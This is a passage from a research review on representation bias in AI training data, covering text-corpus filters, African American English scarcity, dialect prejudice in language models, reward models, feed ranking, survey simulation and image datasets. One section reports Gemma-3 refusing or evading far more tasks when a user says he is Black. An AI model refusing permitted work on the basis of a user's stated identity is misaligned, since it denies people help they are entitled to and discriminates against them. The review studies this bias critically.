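GPT-3's filter was of the second type. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description, using Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as good examples and a random sample of Common Crawl as the contrast. The filter calculates

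score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* measures how often a word or short phrase occurs in the document. Its weight *w* is positive if that word or phrase is more typical of the reference texts and negative if it is more typical of the random pages, and *b* is a constant. The score is the estimated probability that the document came from the reference texts, so it measures how closely the document resembles them, which may not reflect its quality.

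The researchers applied the filter to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, doubling local home values added one percentage point to the average score, and so did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree.

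The effects add up, however. The coefficients imply a difference of about 11 points between a school in an entirely urban county and one in an entirely rural county, if the urban school's area also has home values four times as high and 60% graduates instead of 20%. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so a newspaper's location was a poor guide to its score.

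Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5. If the same pattern holds for other writing, the filter would penalise ordinary social media posts heavily, since most are short and many are in the first person.

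The scores did not match other standards of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored equally well. The scores of English-test essays were much more closely related to the question than to the examiners' marks. Pulitzer-winning poems and plays scored lower than nonfiction.

Lucy and colleagues found that the reference texts had similar effects on adult authors. The table shows the occupations or roles whose pages most often scored in the top or bottom tenth. If roles were unrelated to scores, every figure would be about 10%.

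| Reference texts | Most often in the top tenth | Most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%) | Home inspectors (31%), residential specialists (27%) |
| Wikipedia | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) | Quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%) |

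The Reddit-based filter is the clearest example of one platform's users influencing which other people's writing a model is trained on. The tenth of pages that it scores highest contains about four times as many pages by game developers as a random sample of the same size. Most of the quality filters also gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations.

Nearly every filter retained more pages by individuals than by organisations, even on the same topics, though Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations' pages to score higher. One set of rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages, which tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The study tested each filter separately, whereas developers usually apply several in a row.

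### African American English in twelve corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how much AAE remains after these steps. They ran the Twitter-based dialect model on 12 public, mostly English corpora and counted the documents for which AAE was the most likely variety.

| Corpus | Documents examined | Classified as AAE | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 968 million | 63,189 | 0.007% |
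| OpenWebText | 8 million | 2,684 | 0.03% |
| C4 | 365 million | 280,604 | 0.077% |
| C4 without the block list | 395 million | 447,032 | 0.113% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 176 million | 684,099 | 0.18% or more |

The share was even lower, at 0.0009%, in FineWeb-Edu, which the researchers used as a baseline because it keeps only highly educational pages. RedPajama-v2, whose creators filtered it only lightly, had the highest estimated share, so filtering probably accounts for some of the variation.

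The block list cannot explain most of the scarcity, because AAE would still have made up only 0.113% of C4 without it. OpenWebText, which relies on Reddit votes instead of a quality classifier, also had a very low share. Much of the scarcity in these corpora therefore seems to come from the choice of sources, or from the language and layout rules that run before the block list.

The counts are unreliable. Deas and colleagues asked three AAE speakers with training in linguistics to judge 1,054 of the C4 texts. The higher the model's confidence that a text was in AAE, the less often the speakers found any AAE features in it.

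| Model's probability of AAE | Documents in C4 | Speakers found AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 922 | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 120 | 23.0% |

When each row is weighted by its number of documents, the speakers confirmed about 42%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The model learned from tweets, where a rapper's name may be a useful clue to the author's dialect, but on a web page the name may only mean that someone is selling music. The model presumably also misses some AAE, especially a few lines of it within a long page, so the true share could be higher or lower than the table shows.

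Even among the C4 texts that had features of AAE, the annotators thought that 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these seemed to be machine-generated, and others were imitations, including posts by corporate social media accounts. If the 51% figure holds generally, only about 20 of every 100 documents that the model picked out contain AAE by a native speaker.

Song lyrics account for some of the rest. About 12% of the AAE documents in C4, and nearly 15% in the version without the block list, shared a run of at least eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with a collection of hip-hop lyrics. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because the method misses respelled lyrics and songs outside the collection. But eight tokens is a short run, so some matches may be common phrases. Lyrics are genuine writing, often by AAE speakers, but a model that learned AAE mainly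 from them would learn only a narrow range of its uses.

The annotators judged that 29% of the African American English texts in C4 were inappropriate for a language model to produce and that 25% were likely to reinforce stereotypes. They hardly agreed on either question, so these percentages are unreliable.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters, including recent ones that use a language model to rate each text. On RedPajama-v2, 13 of the 16 gave AAE documents lower scores than white-aligned ones, which makes them more likely to drop AAE. But this test used only documents to which the dialect model gave a probability of at least 80%. When speakers checked C4 texts that met the same threshold, they confirmed AAE in less than a third. Some filters may have been giving low scores to lists of search terms, which a developer would be right to remove.

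In a second test, which used texts from known sources, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of conversations between AAE speakers higher than lyrics or tweets. The test did not include comparable texts in white-aligned English, so it cannot show a bias against AAE. The scores suggest that the filters would keep more natural AAE if the web contained more of it, but such transcripts are scarce online.

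### What share would be right?

Deas and colleagues call AAE under-represented compared with the US population. Black Americans are about 14% of that population, which would make AAE's representation ratio in C4 about 0.006. But not all Black Americans write in AAE, and much of the English-language web comes from companies or other countries.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. About half of C4's pages are on servers in the United States, and about a quarter of the websites that Lucy and colleagues collected belong to individuals. If Black Americans publish as much as other people, individual Black Americans would account for

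14% × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 1.75% of the pages.

Suppose further that half of them use AAE and write a tenth of their web pages in it. AAE would then make up about 0.09% of all pages, and the 0.077% measured in C4 would give a ratio of nearly 0.9. If they wrote half of their pages in AAE, the expected share would be 0.44% and the ratio 0.18. The last two assumptions are invented, and the measured share is itself doubtful. AAE is certainly rare in these corpora, but nobody seems to have the figures needed to work out how under-represented it is.

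The same difficulty arises with British and American English. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compared 1,813 pairs of equivalent words or spellings in six corpora. For words with two spellings, the American version made up an average of 73% of uses in Wikipedia, 75% in C4 and 87% in a collection of books. American forms were also more common in all 21 datasets they examined from later stages of training. An even split is not obviously the right target, though it is a convenient reference point. The United States has far more people than Britain, but schools and newspapers in India, Nigeria and elsewhere follow British conventions.

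For a system that has to understand everyone, coverage may be a better standard than proportion. If the rough estimate for C4 also applied to Dolma, about 600,000 of Dolma's 3.1 million AAE documents would be by native speakers. Those might be enough to learn many features of the dialect, even though they are a tiny share of the corpus, but they might be inadequate if most of the documents were about music.

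### From scarce text to a model's behaviour

Some later work treats the scarcity as an established cause of unfair behaviour. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) traces dialect bias in language models to pretraining and cites the low shares of AAE reported in *Data Caricatures* as the reason models lack good examples of it. But Deas and colleagues present the corpora only as a potential source of bias, and they did not test the effect by training a model on different amounts of AAE.

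Dodge and colleagues came closer to connecting a corpus with a model's behaviour, though they studied text about groups rather than text by them. They gave 294,000 questions to a model whose pretraining included C4, asking it to choose between people of two ethnicities. The model tended to associate "Jewish" with positive descriptions and "Arab" with negative ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles, so a different choice of sources would have changed the associations in the corpus. The researchers acknowledge that they did not show the text caused the model's answers.

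Developers can deliberately change the mix of text, but balancing it may mean discarding data. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) describes a corpus for South Africa's eleven official written languages, built from existing collections and filtered to remove boilerplate and other uninformative text. The developers tried limiting English and Afrikaans to 25% of the training data each. They eventually kept the natural proportions because the limit would have meant discarding usable text, which was already scarce. The corpus still included all eleven languages, but in unequal amounts.

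## Language models judging speakers and standing in for the public

Companies have begun to use language models to screen job applicants and choose posts for social media feeds, and some researchers use them to imitate survey respondents. A model that screens people may rate someone lower for writing in African American English (AAE), and one that imitates the public may reproduce some groups' opinions better than others'. Representation bias is a plausible cause of both problems, because AAE is rare in pretraining corpora and many platforms have few older users. But a model can also learn stereotypes from text that is common in its training data, or acquire preferences when developers tune it after pretraining.

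### The matched-guise method

A model that gives low ratings to people who write in AAE may do so because of their subject matter rather than their dialect. Sociolinguists have long separated the two with the matched-guise method, in which listeners hear the same content in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the method for language models. They paired 2,019 tweets in AAE with translations into standard English. For example, they paired "I be so happy when I wake up" with "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word.

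Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, who applied the method to housing, calculate a score for each adjective:

*q* = log P(adjective | dialect version) − log P(adjective | standard version)

They also adjust for the adjective's length. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the AAE version and 1% after the standard version, *q* is log 2, or about 0.69. An average above zero across many pairs means the model associates laziness with the dialect.

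The translations change spelling and formality as well as grammar, so a model might associate bad traits with untidy writing. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard text could adequately explain the results. Because real applicants never submit matching texts, they also compared 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect and found similar results.

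### Jobs, convictions and sentences

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took their adjectives from a series of studies, begun in 1933, that asked Americans to choose words describing ethnic groups. The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the five adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans when the prompt named them, and the five it associated most strongly with African American English (AAE) when the prompt did not mention race.

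| Model | Prompt names African Americans | Prompt contains AAE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

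The researchers call the first kind of association overt and the second covert. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, every overt adjective was positive and every covert adjective was negative. The covert adjectives were less favourable than the ones people chose in any of the earlier studies, including the one from 1933. That comparison is not quite fair, because the people in those studies were judging a named group, as the models were in the overt test. Asking people today to judge the same tweets would give a better benchmark.

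The models also matched the writers to occupations. They associated AAE most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with jobs that need a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist. The strength of an occupation's association with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in occupational prestige.

In two imaginary trials, a single text by the defendant was the only evidence.

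| Outcome | Text in AAE | Text in standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence instead of life, for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

These rates are averages over the models. Relative to standard English, AAE raised convictions by about a tenth and death sentences by about a fifth. A 62% conviction rate based on an unrelated tweet shows how little the task resembles a trial. The percentages therefore don't indicate likely court outcomes, but they do show that dialect alone can change a model's answer.

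### Later tests of dialect and stated identity

More recent models show similar associations. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate the same 2,019 pairs for 12 traits from 1 to 5. The models rated the AAE versions as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and the gaps grew when a prompt showed both versions together. This increase was less consistent in other Llama models.

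Naming the dialect in the prompt made the gaps even larger. Kondapally and colleagues describe this as contrary to the earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues, but that work named a racial group, not a dialect. Developers may have trained models to describe African Americans positively without doing the same for speakers of named dialects. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found more bias when prompts named a dialect than when they used it. The models associated German dialect speakers with being uneducated but also friendly, as people tend to do.

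Abdullah and Orji tried to separate a dialect's prestige from its speakers' identity. They gave ten open-weight (freely downloadable) models 260 sentences in standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English. All ten associated AAE and Pidgin with worse housing-related adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin usually did worst. Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English when the prompt concerned a prospective tenant, but worse as the relationship became closer, as with a roommate. The models therefore do not penalise everything Nigerian. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, which may exaggerate features that models associate with Nigeria, even though two native speakers checked them.

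Stating an identity can also do more harm than using the associated dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* gave 2,219 short writing tasks to two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be a Black man than when he claimed to be a White man. Qwen never refused. About 98% of Gemma's refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than explicit policy refusals.

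The study describes dialect as a "jailbreak" that gets around the model's safeguards, but its counts do not support this for AAE. A jailbreak would reduce the number of tasks the model evades, yet Gemma evaded 116 tasks when the instruction was in AAE and 95 when it was in standard English with no stated identity. It evaded 630 when the user said he was Black. The study also used only one AAE instruction, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help", so the result may not hold for other wording.

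Most of these models are small or no longer new. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) includes a more recent commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but uses only 15 pairs of prompts. Törnberg's 2026 comparison, which also finds a penalty for AAE in hiring judgements, includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. None of these tests covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

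### Reward models and "corrected" AAE

Tuning could add to the bias. Many developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use its scores to tune a language model. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and on versions that a program had translated into AAE.

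The reward models picked the preferred answer less often in African American English (AAE) than in standard English, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model correctly favoured refusing to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN when the request was in standard English, but favoured revealing it when the request omitted the word "is".

All 17 reward models also scored the standard English answers higher than the translated ones. But when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. The translation program may therefore have caused much of the apparent bias against AAE. In an earlier test, AAE speakers had rated some of its output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. However, the human-written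 texts were unlike the material reward models normally score, because most were tweets and none answered a prompt.

When a prompt was in AAE, the reward models gave higher scores to replies in standard English than to replies in AAE. Training on these scores would teach a chatbot not to answer in the user's dialect, though some users may prefer standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

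*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) looked for a similar preference in six open-weight models, including Gemma-3-27B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-70B. It used 17,479 real AAE tweets and another language model's translations of them into standard English. Given the beginning of a tweet in AAE, all six models gave a higher probability to a standard English ending than to the AAE one. But when the researchers asked which ending was better, Gemma-3 chose the AAE one 63% of the time. Despite the title, the experiment did not test whether models change AAE when they edit a user's text.

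The models also labeled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. To allow for translation errors, the study translated the standard English versions back into AAE and kept only tweets whose original and back-translated versions got the same label. Even among these, switching to standard English changed the label for 13% to 48% of tweets, depending on the model.

The upper end of that range is misleading, because some models give inconsistent labels even when the dialect stays the same. The study's agreement rates imply that Llama-3.1-70B changed its label for about 47% of tweets between two AAE versions, almost as often as between AAE and standard English (53%). For Gemma-3, the figures were about 3% and 15%. Gemma-3's 15%, though lower than Llama's 53%, is therefore much better evidence of a dialect effect.

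### From test prompts to decisions about people

None of these experiments followed a real applicant, tenant or defendant. A real application contains a work history and other information that might outweigh dialect, and many people who use AAE with friends would not use it in a cover letter. But some screening systems analyse applicants' social media posts, where AAE is more common. And because recruiters have to rank people, even a tiny penalty can decide between two otherwise equal candidates.

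Selecting posts for feeds is closer to how language models are currently used. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) report that X has ranked its feeds with Grok, its own language model, since November 2025, and that Bluesky has launched Attie, a feed builder powered by Claude. They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on real posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each of 5,400 trials, a model received the text of 100 random posts and picked ten. They varied the prompts, requesting informative posts in some and posts that would provoke debate in others.

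The models preferred polarised posts under nearly every prompt. On X, they also picked more posts by left-leaning authors than chance would predict.

| Authors on X | Share of available posts | Share of picks | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 17.9% | 26.9% | 1.50 |
| Right-leaning | 43.4% | 39.2% | 0.90 |

In this ratio, the models' picks are the dataset and the available posts are the target population. The models never saw who wrote a post, so the difference must come from the posts' content, perhaps because left-leaning authors wrote more about the subjects the models favoured. Asking the models for posts likely to be popular nearly eliminated the left-leaning authors' advantage.

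Two other language models had inferred the authors' politics from their profiles and posts, and could not classify 37% of the authors. Differences by sex were small and varied between models. Results by minority status are not informative, because minority status was unknown for 48% of authors. The simulation also left out likes, replies and each reader's interests, which a real feed might use, so the gap on X could be larger or smaller.

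### Whose survey answers the models match

A model can fail as a stand-in for the public if its answers match some groups' opinions much less well than others'. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with how 60 groups of Americans had answered.

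Their measure for a question with *N* ordered answers is

match = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

*W* is the average number of steps that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all". Half of a group choose the second answer and half choose the third, but the model puts all its probability on the second. Half of the probability has to move one step, so *W* is 0.5 and the match is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. The overall score is the average across questions.

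All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model not tuned on human feedback, with text-davinci-003, a later model that was.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
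| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model was relatively closer to liberals and people with high incomes, but it matched every group in the table, including liberals, less well than davinci did. The match was worse largely because the tuned model usually gave more than 99% of the probability to a single answer. It reproduced the most common liberal or moderate opinion and left out the people who disagreed, for example giving Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

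This flattening is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace survey respondents with a model. Suppose 60% of a group support a policy, but the model assigns a 99% probability to support. A thousand simulated respondents would include about 990 supporters instead of 600, and simulating more respondents would not correct the error.

Researchers usually get a language model to imitate a particular group by describing a respondent from that group in the prompt. Santurkar and colleagues tried this for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, using three kinds of description and keeping the best result for each question. Most models came slightly closer to the groups' opinions, but the improvement was similar across groups, so the models still matched some groups better than others.

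All nine models matched some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and frequent churchgoers. In OpenAI's published research on tuning, almost none of the workers who gave feedback were 65 or over. The feedback cannot be the only reason for the poor match, because the untuned models also matched these groups poorly. A shortage of older people's writing in the pretraining corpora is a plausible explanation, but Santurkar and colleagues did not measure whose writing those corpora contained. All nine models are now old, and a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from the opinions it expresses in conversation.

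### Does the training text cause the differences?

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, came closer to a direct test by changing the training text. They further trained separate copies of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on left-leaning Reddit forums, right-leaning Reddit forums, left-leaning news and right-leaning news. The four collections were similar in size, and the team had first removed posts that a classifier rated as hateful. They then trained every copy to detect hate speech on the same labelled examples, so only the political text differed.

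The text changed the model's answers to political statements. On a scale of social attitudes from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's score from 2.97 to −3.03, though most other shifts were much smaller. The table shows how well each copy detected hate speech against different groups, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Target of the hate speech | Reddit, left | Reddit, right | News, left | News, right |
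|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.8 | 88.0 | 89.9 | 88.8 |
| Muslims | 89.9 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.0 | 88.4 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| Jews | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.9 | 89.7 |
| Asian people | 90.7 | 89.7 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| Latino people | 91.2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 90.0 |
| Women | 87.4 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 86.4 |
| Christians | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| Men | 86.2 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| White people | 85.1 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 86.4 |

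Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning text helped models detect hatred of minorities, while right-leaning text helped them detect hatred of dominant groups such as men and White people. The news results fit this conclusion, but the Reddit results fit it only in part, since the model trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored lowest of all at detecting hatred of men.

The effects are also small. Swapping left-leaning for right-leaning text changed the scores by at most 2.5 points, and some of that may be chance, because each group had only part of the test posts. Within each copy, the gap between the best- and worst-protected groups was larger, at 4 to 6 points. All the copies had the same labelled examples, so those examples, or the difficulty of the posts, probably mattered more than the political text.

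This is good evidence that the choice of Reddit forums can slightly change which groups a filter protects. The experiment varied the political views in the text but not the amount of text by each group, so it is not evidence about the effect of having little text by a group.

Some of the evidence on dialect points away from scarce data as the cause of bias. Hofmann and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained on the same data, and found that larger ones were better at predicting AAE text but had stronger covert prejudice against its speakers. If poor comprehension caused the prejudice, the larger models should have had less of it. The correction study found that models had already learned more AAE than their usual choices suggested. It used pairs of tweets to find a pattern of internal activity associated with AAE. Strengthening this pattern while the models were running, without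 retraining them, raised the share of AAE endings they chose after AAE text by roughly 20 percentage points.

Hofmann and colleagues suspect that the prejudice comes from pretraining text that stereotypes AAE speakers, including parodies of the dialect. If so, the prejudice would be mainly historical bias, and adding AAE text would help only if it weakened the stereotype. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training one model with such text and one without. Their comparison of model sizes also does not show what would happen if a corpus contained ten times as much AAE.

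Tuning seems to affect dialect prejudice and opinions differently. GPT-3.5, which was tuned on human feedback, made much more favourable overt associations than its predecessor, GPT-3, which was not. But their covert associations were almost equally unfavourable, at about −1.0 and −1.1 on a scale from −2 to 2, so the prejudice probably predates the tuning. By contrast, the opinions of OpenAI's models were relatively closer to those of liberal and wealthy people after tuning. Both comparisons are only suggestive, because the models may have differed in other ways too.

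Further training aimed at dialect can reduce the prejudice without a new pretraining corpus. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give each AAE tweet the same score it had given the standard English version. This narrowed the gaps for several traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement was inconsistent when it compared the two versions side by side.

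## Image recognition trained on Flickr, Instagram and web photos

Few studies of language models have varied how much text a group supplies and measured the result. Researchers have come closer to doing this with images. Their experiments suggest adding photos of an underrepresented group can help that group a good deal, but the gain depends on which photos developers add and how they label them.

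### How Flickr photos became training data

Flickr, a photo-sharing site that opened in 2004, was useful to developers because many of its users let others reuse their pictures. In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned the site, released YFCC100M, a collection of 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse under stated conditions. Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015) report in *YFCC100M* that they included as many videos and photos with map coordinates as they could, and these made up about half of the collection. The rest was a random sample of Flickr's Creative Commons photos.

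YFCC100M closely matched a random sample of 100 million public Flickr items in subjects, cameras and countries. This shows that the collection resembles Flickr, which may not itself be representative of the world. According to *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015), the photos came from 578,268 users, or about 172 photos per user. The only cities where more than 10,000 users had taken pictures were London, Paris, Tokyo, New York, San Francisco and Hong Kong.

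Flickr also supplied the face images in MegaFace and FFHQ. MegaFace, with 4.7 million images, was a standard test of face recognition for years. Developers use FFHQ to train face generators. According to *For a semiotic AI* (2024), its faces vary widely in age and ethnicity, though a dataset can include every group and still have few examples of some.

IBM built another dataset, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), to support research on fairness. It contains about a million faces from YFCC100M, taken only from colour photos with a reasonably large, sharp, front-facing face. The researchers did not select by demographic group, and they acknowledge that the skew among Flickr's users carries over. Their face-detection program would have added to the skew if it missed some groups more often than others.

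*FairFace* (2019) describes an attempt to correct the skew toward White faces. The researchers labelled 7,125 random faces from YFCC100M, estimated the demographic mix in each country's photos, and adjusted how many they took from each country. Many other face datasets have a similar skew. Of eight that Merler and colleagues compared, six had more than 80% lighter-skinned faces, and in one of them, IMDB-Face, only 1.7% of the faces showed people over 60.

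Flickr has few photos from African countries, and visitors take most of them. In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) searched the site for the names of 54 African and four European countries. They found 129,518 geotagged photos for Switzerland, or about 15 per 1,000 residents, and 7,303 for Sierra Leone, or about 0.9 per 1,000. Judging by the locations in users' profiles, foreigners took 4.3 times as many of the Sierra Leone photos as locals did, compared with 1.4 times for Switzerland.

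Most of the African and European photos in a smaller sample showed outdoor public places, so a model could learn little from them about the inside of a home in Sierra Leone. Sampling by keyword also caused errors. Of the photos with a known location from a search for "Chad", only 5% were from Chad, while 55% were from the United States, where Chad is a man's name.

### Bridegrooms, soap and spices

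Two early studies tested classifiers on pictures from countries that supply few training photos. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) began by estimating where the 9 million photos in Open Images came from. They could locate roughly 2 million, of which about 32% were from the United States and 2% from India. With the world as the target population, the representation ratio is about 7 for the United States and 0.1 for India.

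They then asked people in Hyderabad to find online pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled these men "chain mail", a kind of armour. The researchers' maps of which parts of the pictures had most influenced the classifier highlighted the men's faces, so unfamiliar clothing may not fully explain the errors.

The study compared the probabilities that classifiers gave to the correct label, so it does not measure how much more often they were wrong. The test pictures also came from web searches that rely partly on image classifiers. Those searches may have missed the pictures that classifiers are worst at labeling, in which case the study understates the problem.

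In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested the accuracy of six systems, including those of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, on Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. They counted a system as correct if any of its top five guesses matched the item. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for homes with incomes over $3,500. It was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for homes in Somalia and Burkina Faso than for homes in the United States. Microsoft's system labelled soap in a Nepali home as food, cheese and bread, and Amazon's labelled a Filipino family's spices as beer.

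DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes: common image datasets contain few photos from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and the datasets' creators used English words to search for photos. A Flickr search for "wedding" in Hindi returns very different pictures from the same search in English. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not retrain a system to test them. Location cannot be the only cause, because accuracy also rose with income among 2,221 photos taken in India.

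The test may account for part of the gap. Dollar Street labels some objects by their use, so a pot that a poor family uses to keep food cool counts as a "refrigerator". A system that calls it a pot may be marked wrong for a sensible answer. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) addresses this by adding the usual name of each object, such as "straw mat" for an item filed under "bed".

### A billion Instagram images

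Training on a much larger and less selective collection might narrow such gaps. Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, trained models on a billion random, unfiltered and unlabelled public Instagram images from outside the European Union. The models learned to give similar internal codes to two altered versions of the same picture. A sample of the images came from 192 countries, most often the United States.

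The researchers compared these models with one trained on ImageNet, whose creators had selected and labelled the images. One test used faces from 2,982 videos, with up to two videos per person. For each face, a model found the most similar one in a second collection and was correct if both faces had the same gender. The other test was Dollar Street. The table shows the percentage correct.

| | ImageNet | Instagram, same-size model | Instagram, larger model |
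|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 67.5 | 86.7 | 93.9 |
| Men | 91.8 | 96.1 | 95.8 |
| Darker skin | 73.6 | 86.8 | 92.9 |
| Lighter skin | 82.1 | 94.2 | 96.2 |
| Low-income homes | 48.3 | 59.5 | 59.7 |
| High-income homes | 77.9 | 86.0 | 86.6 |

For models of the same size, the gap between men and women fell from 24 points to 9. The training method cannot explain this, because the same method gave a gap of 31 points when the researchers used it on ImageNet. The skin-tone gap only fell from 8.5 points to 7.4, and the income gap from 29.6 to 26.5. Making the model larger nearly closed the gender and skin-tone gaps, but not the income gap.

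Goyal and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose by 23% for low-income homes and only 10% for high-income ones. But the error rate fell by 22% for low-income homes (from 51.7% to 40.5%) and by 37% for high-income homes (from 22.1% to 14.0%). The low-income error rate therefore went from 2.3 times the high-income rate to 2.9 times.

The researchers attribute the gains to the diversity of Instagram's images. But the Instagram collection was also nearly 800 times as large as ImageNet and contained more pictures of people, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these differences. Before the Dollar Street test, the team also trained every model on 127,000 labelled images from a larger version of ImageNet, which may have restored some of ImageNet's Western slant. The gender test is limited too, because it covers only two genders and many uses of image recognition don't involve guessing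 gender. Goyal and colleagues ask developers not to treat the results as validation for any particular use.

### Faces in LAION-5B

Many image generators have learned from LAION-5B, a public list of billions of web images with captions. Its organisers withdrew it in 2023 after researchers found harmful content, and released a cleaned version in 2024. For *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) tried to download about a million images from the new version but could retrieve fewer than half, which yielded 79,902 usable faces.

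Two programs then estimated each person's age, gender and race. Both classified 50% to 60% of the faces as White and estimated that most people were aged 20 to 39. One estimated that 57% to 61% were male, and the other estimated more than 70%. Women were over-represented among younger people and under-represented among older ones. The multilingual part of the collection was slightly more racially diverse than the English part, but also more male.

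With so many faces, the sampling margin of error is only about half a percentage point, but errors in inferring demographics could be much larger. One of the programs correctly classifies the race of 93.7% of White faces and 75.4% of others in its own tests. If it mistook every misclassified non-White face for a White one, a measured White share of 55% would mean a true share of only 44%. The real error is probably smaller, because the program would assign some of those faces to other minority groups.

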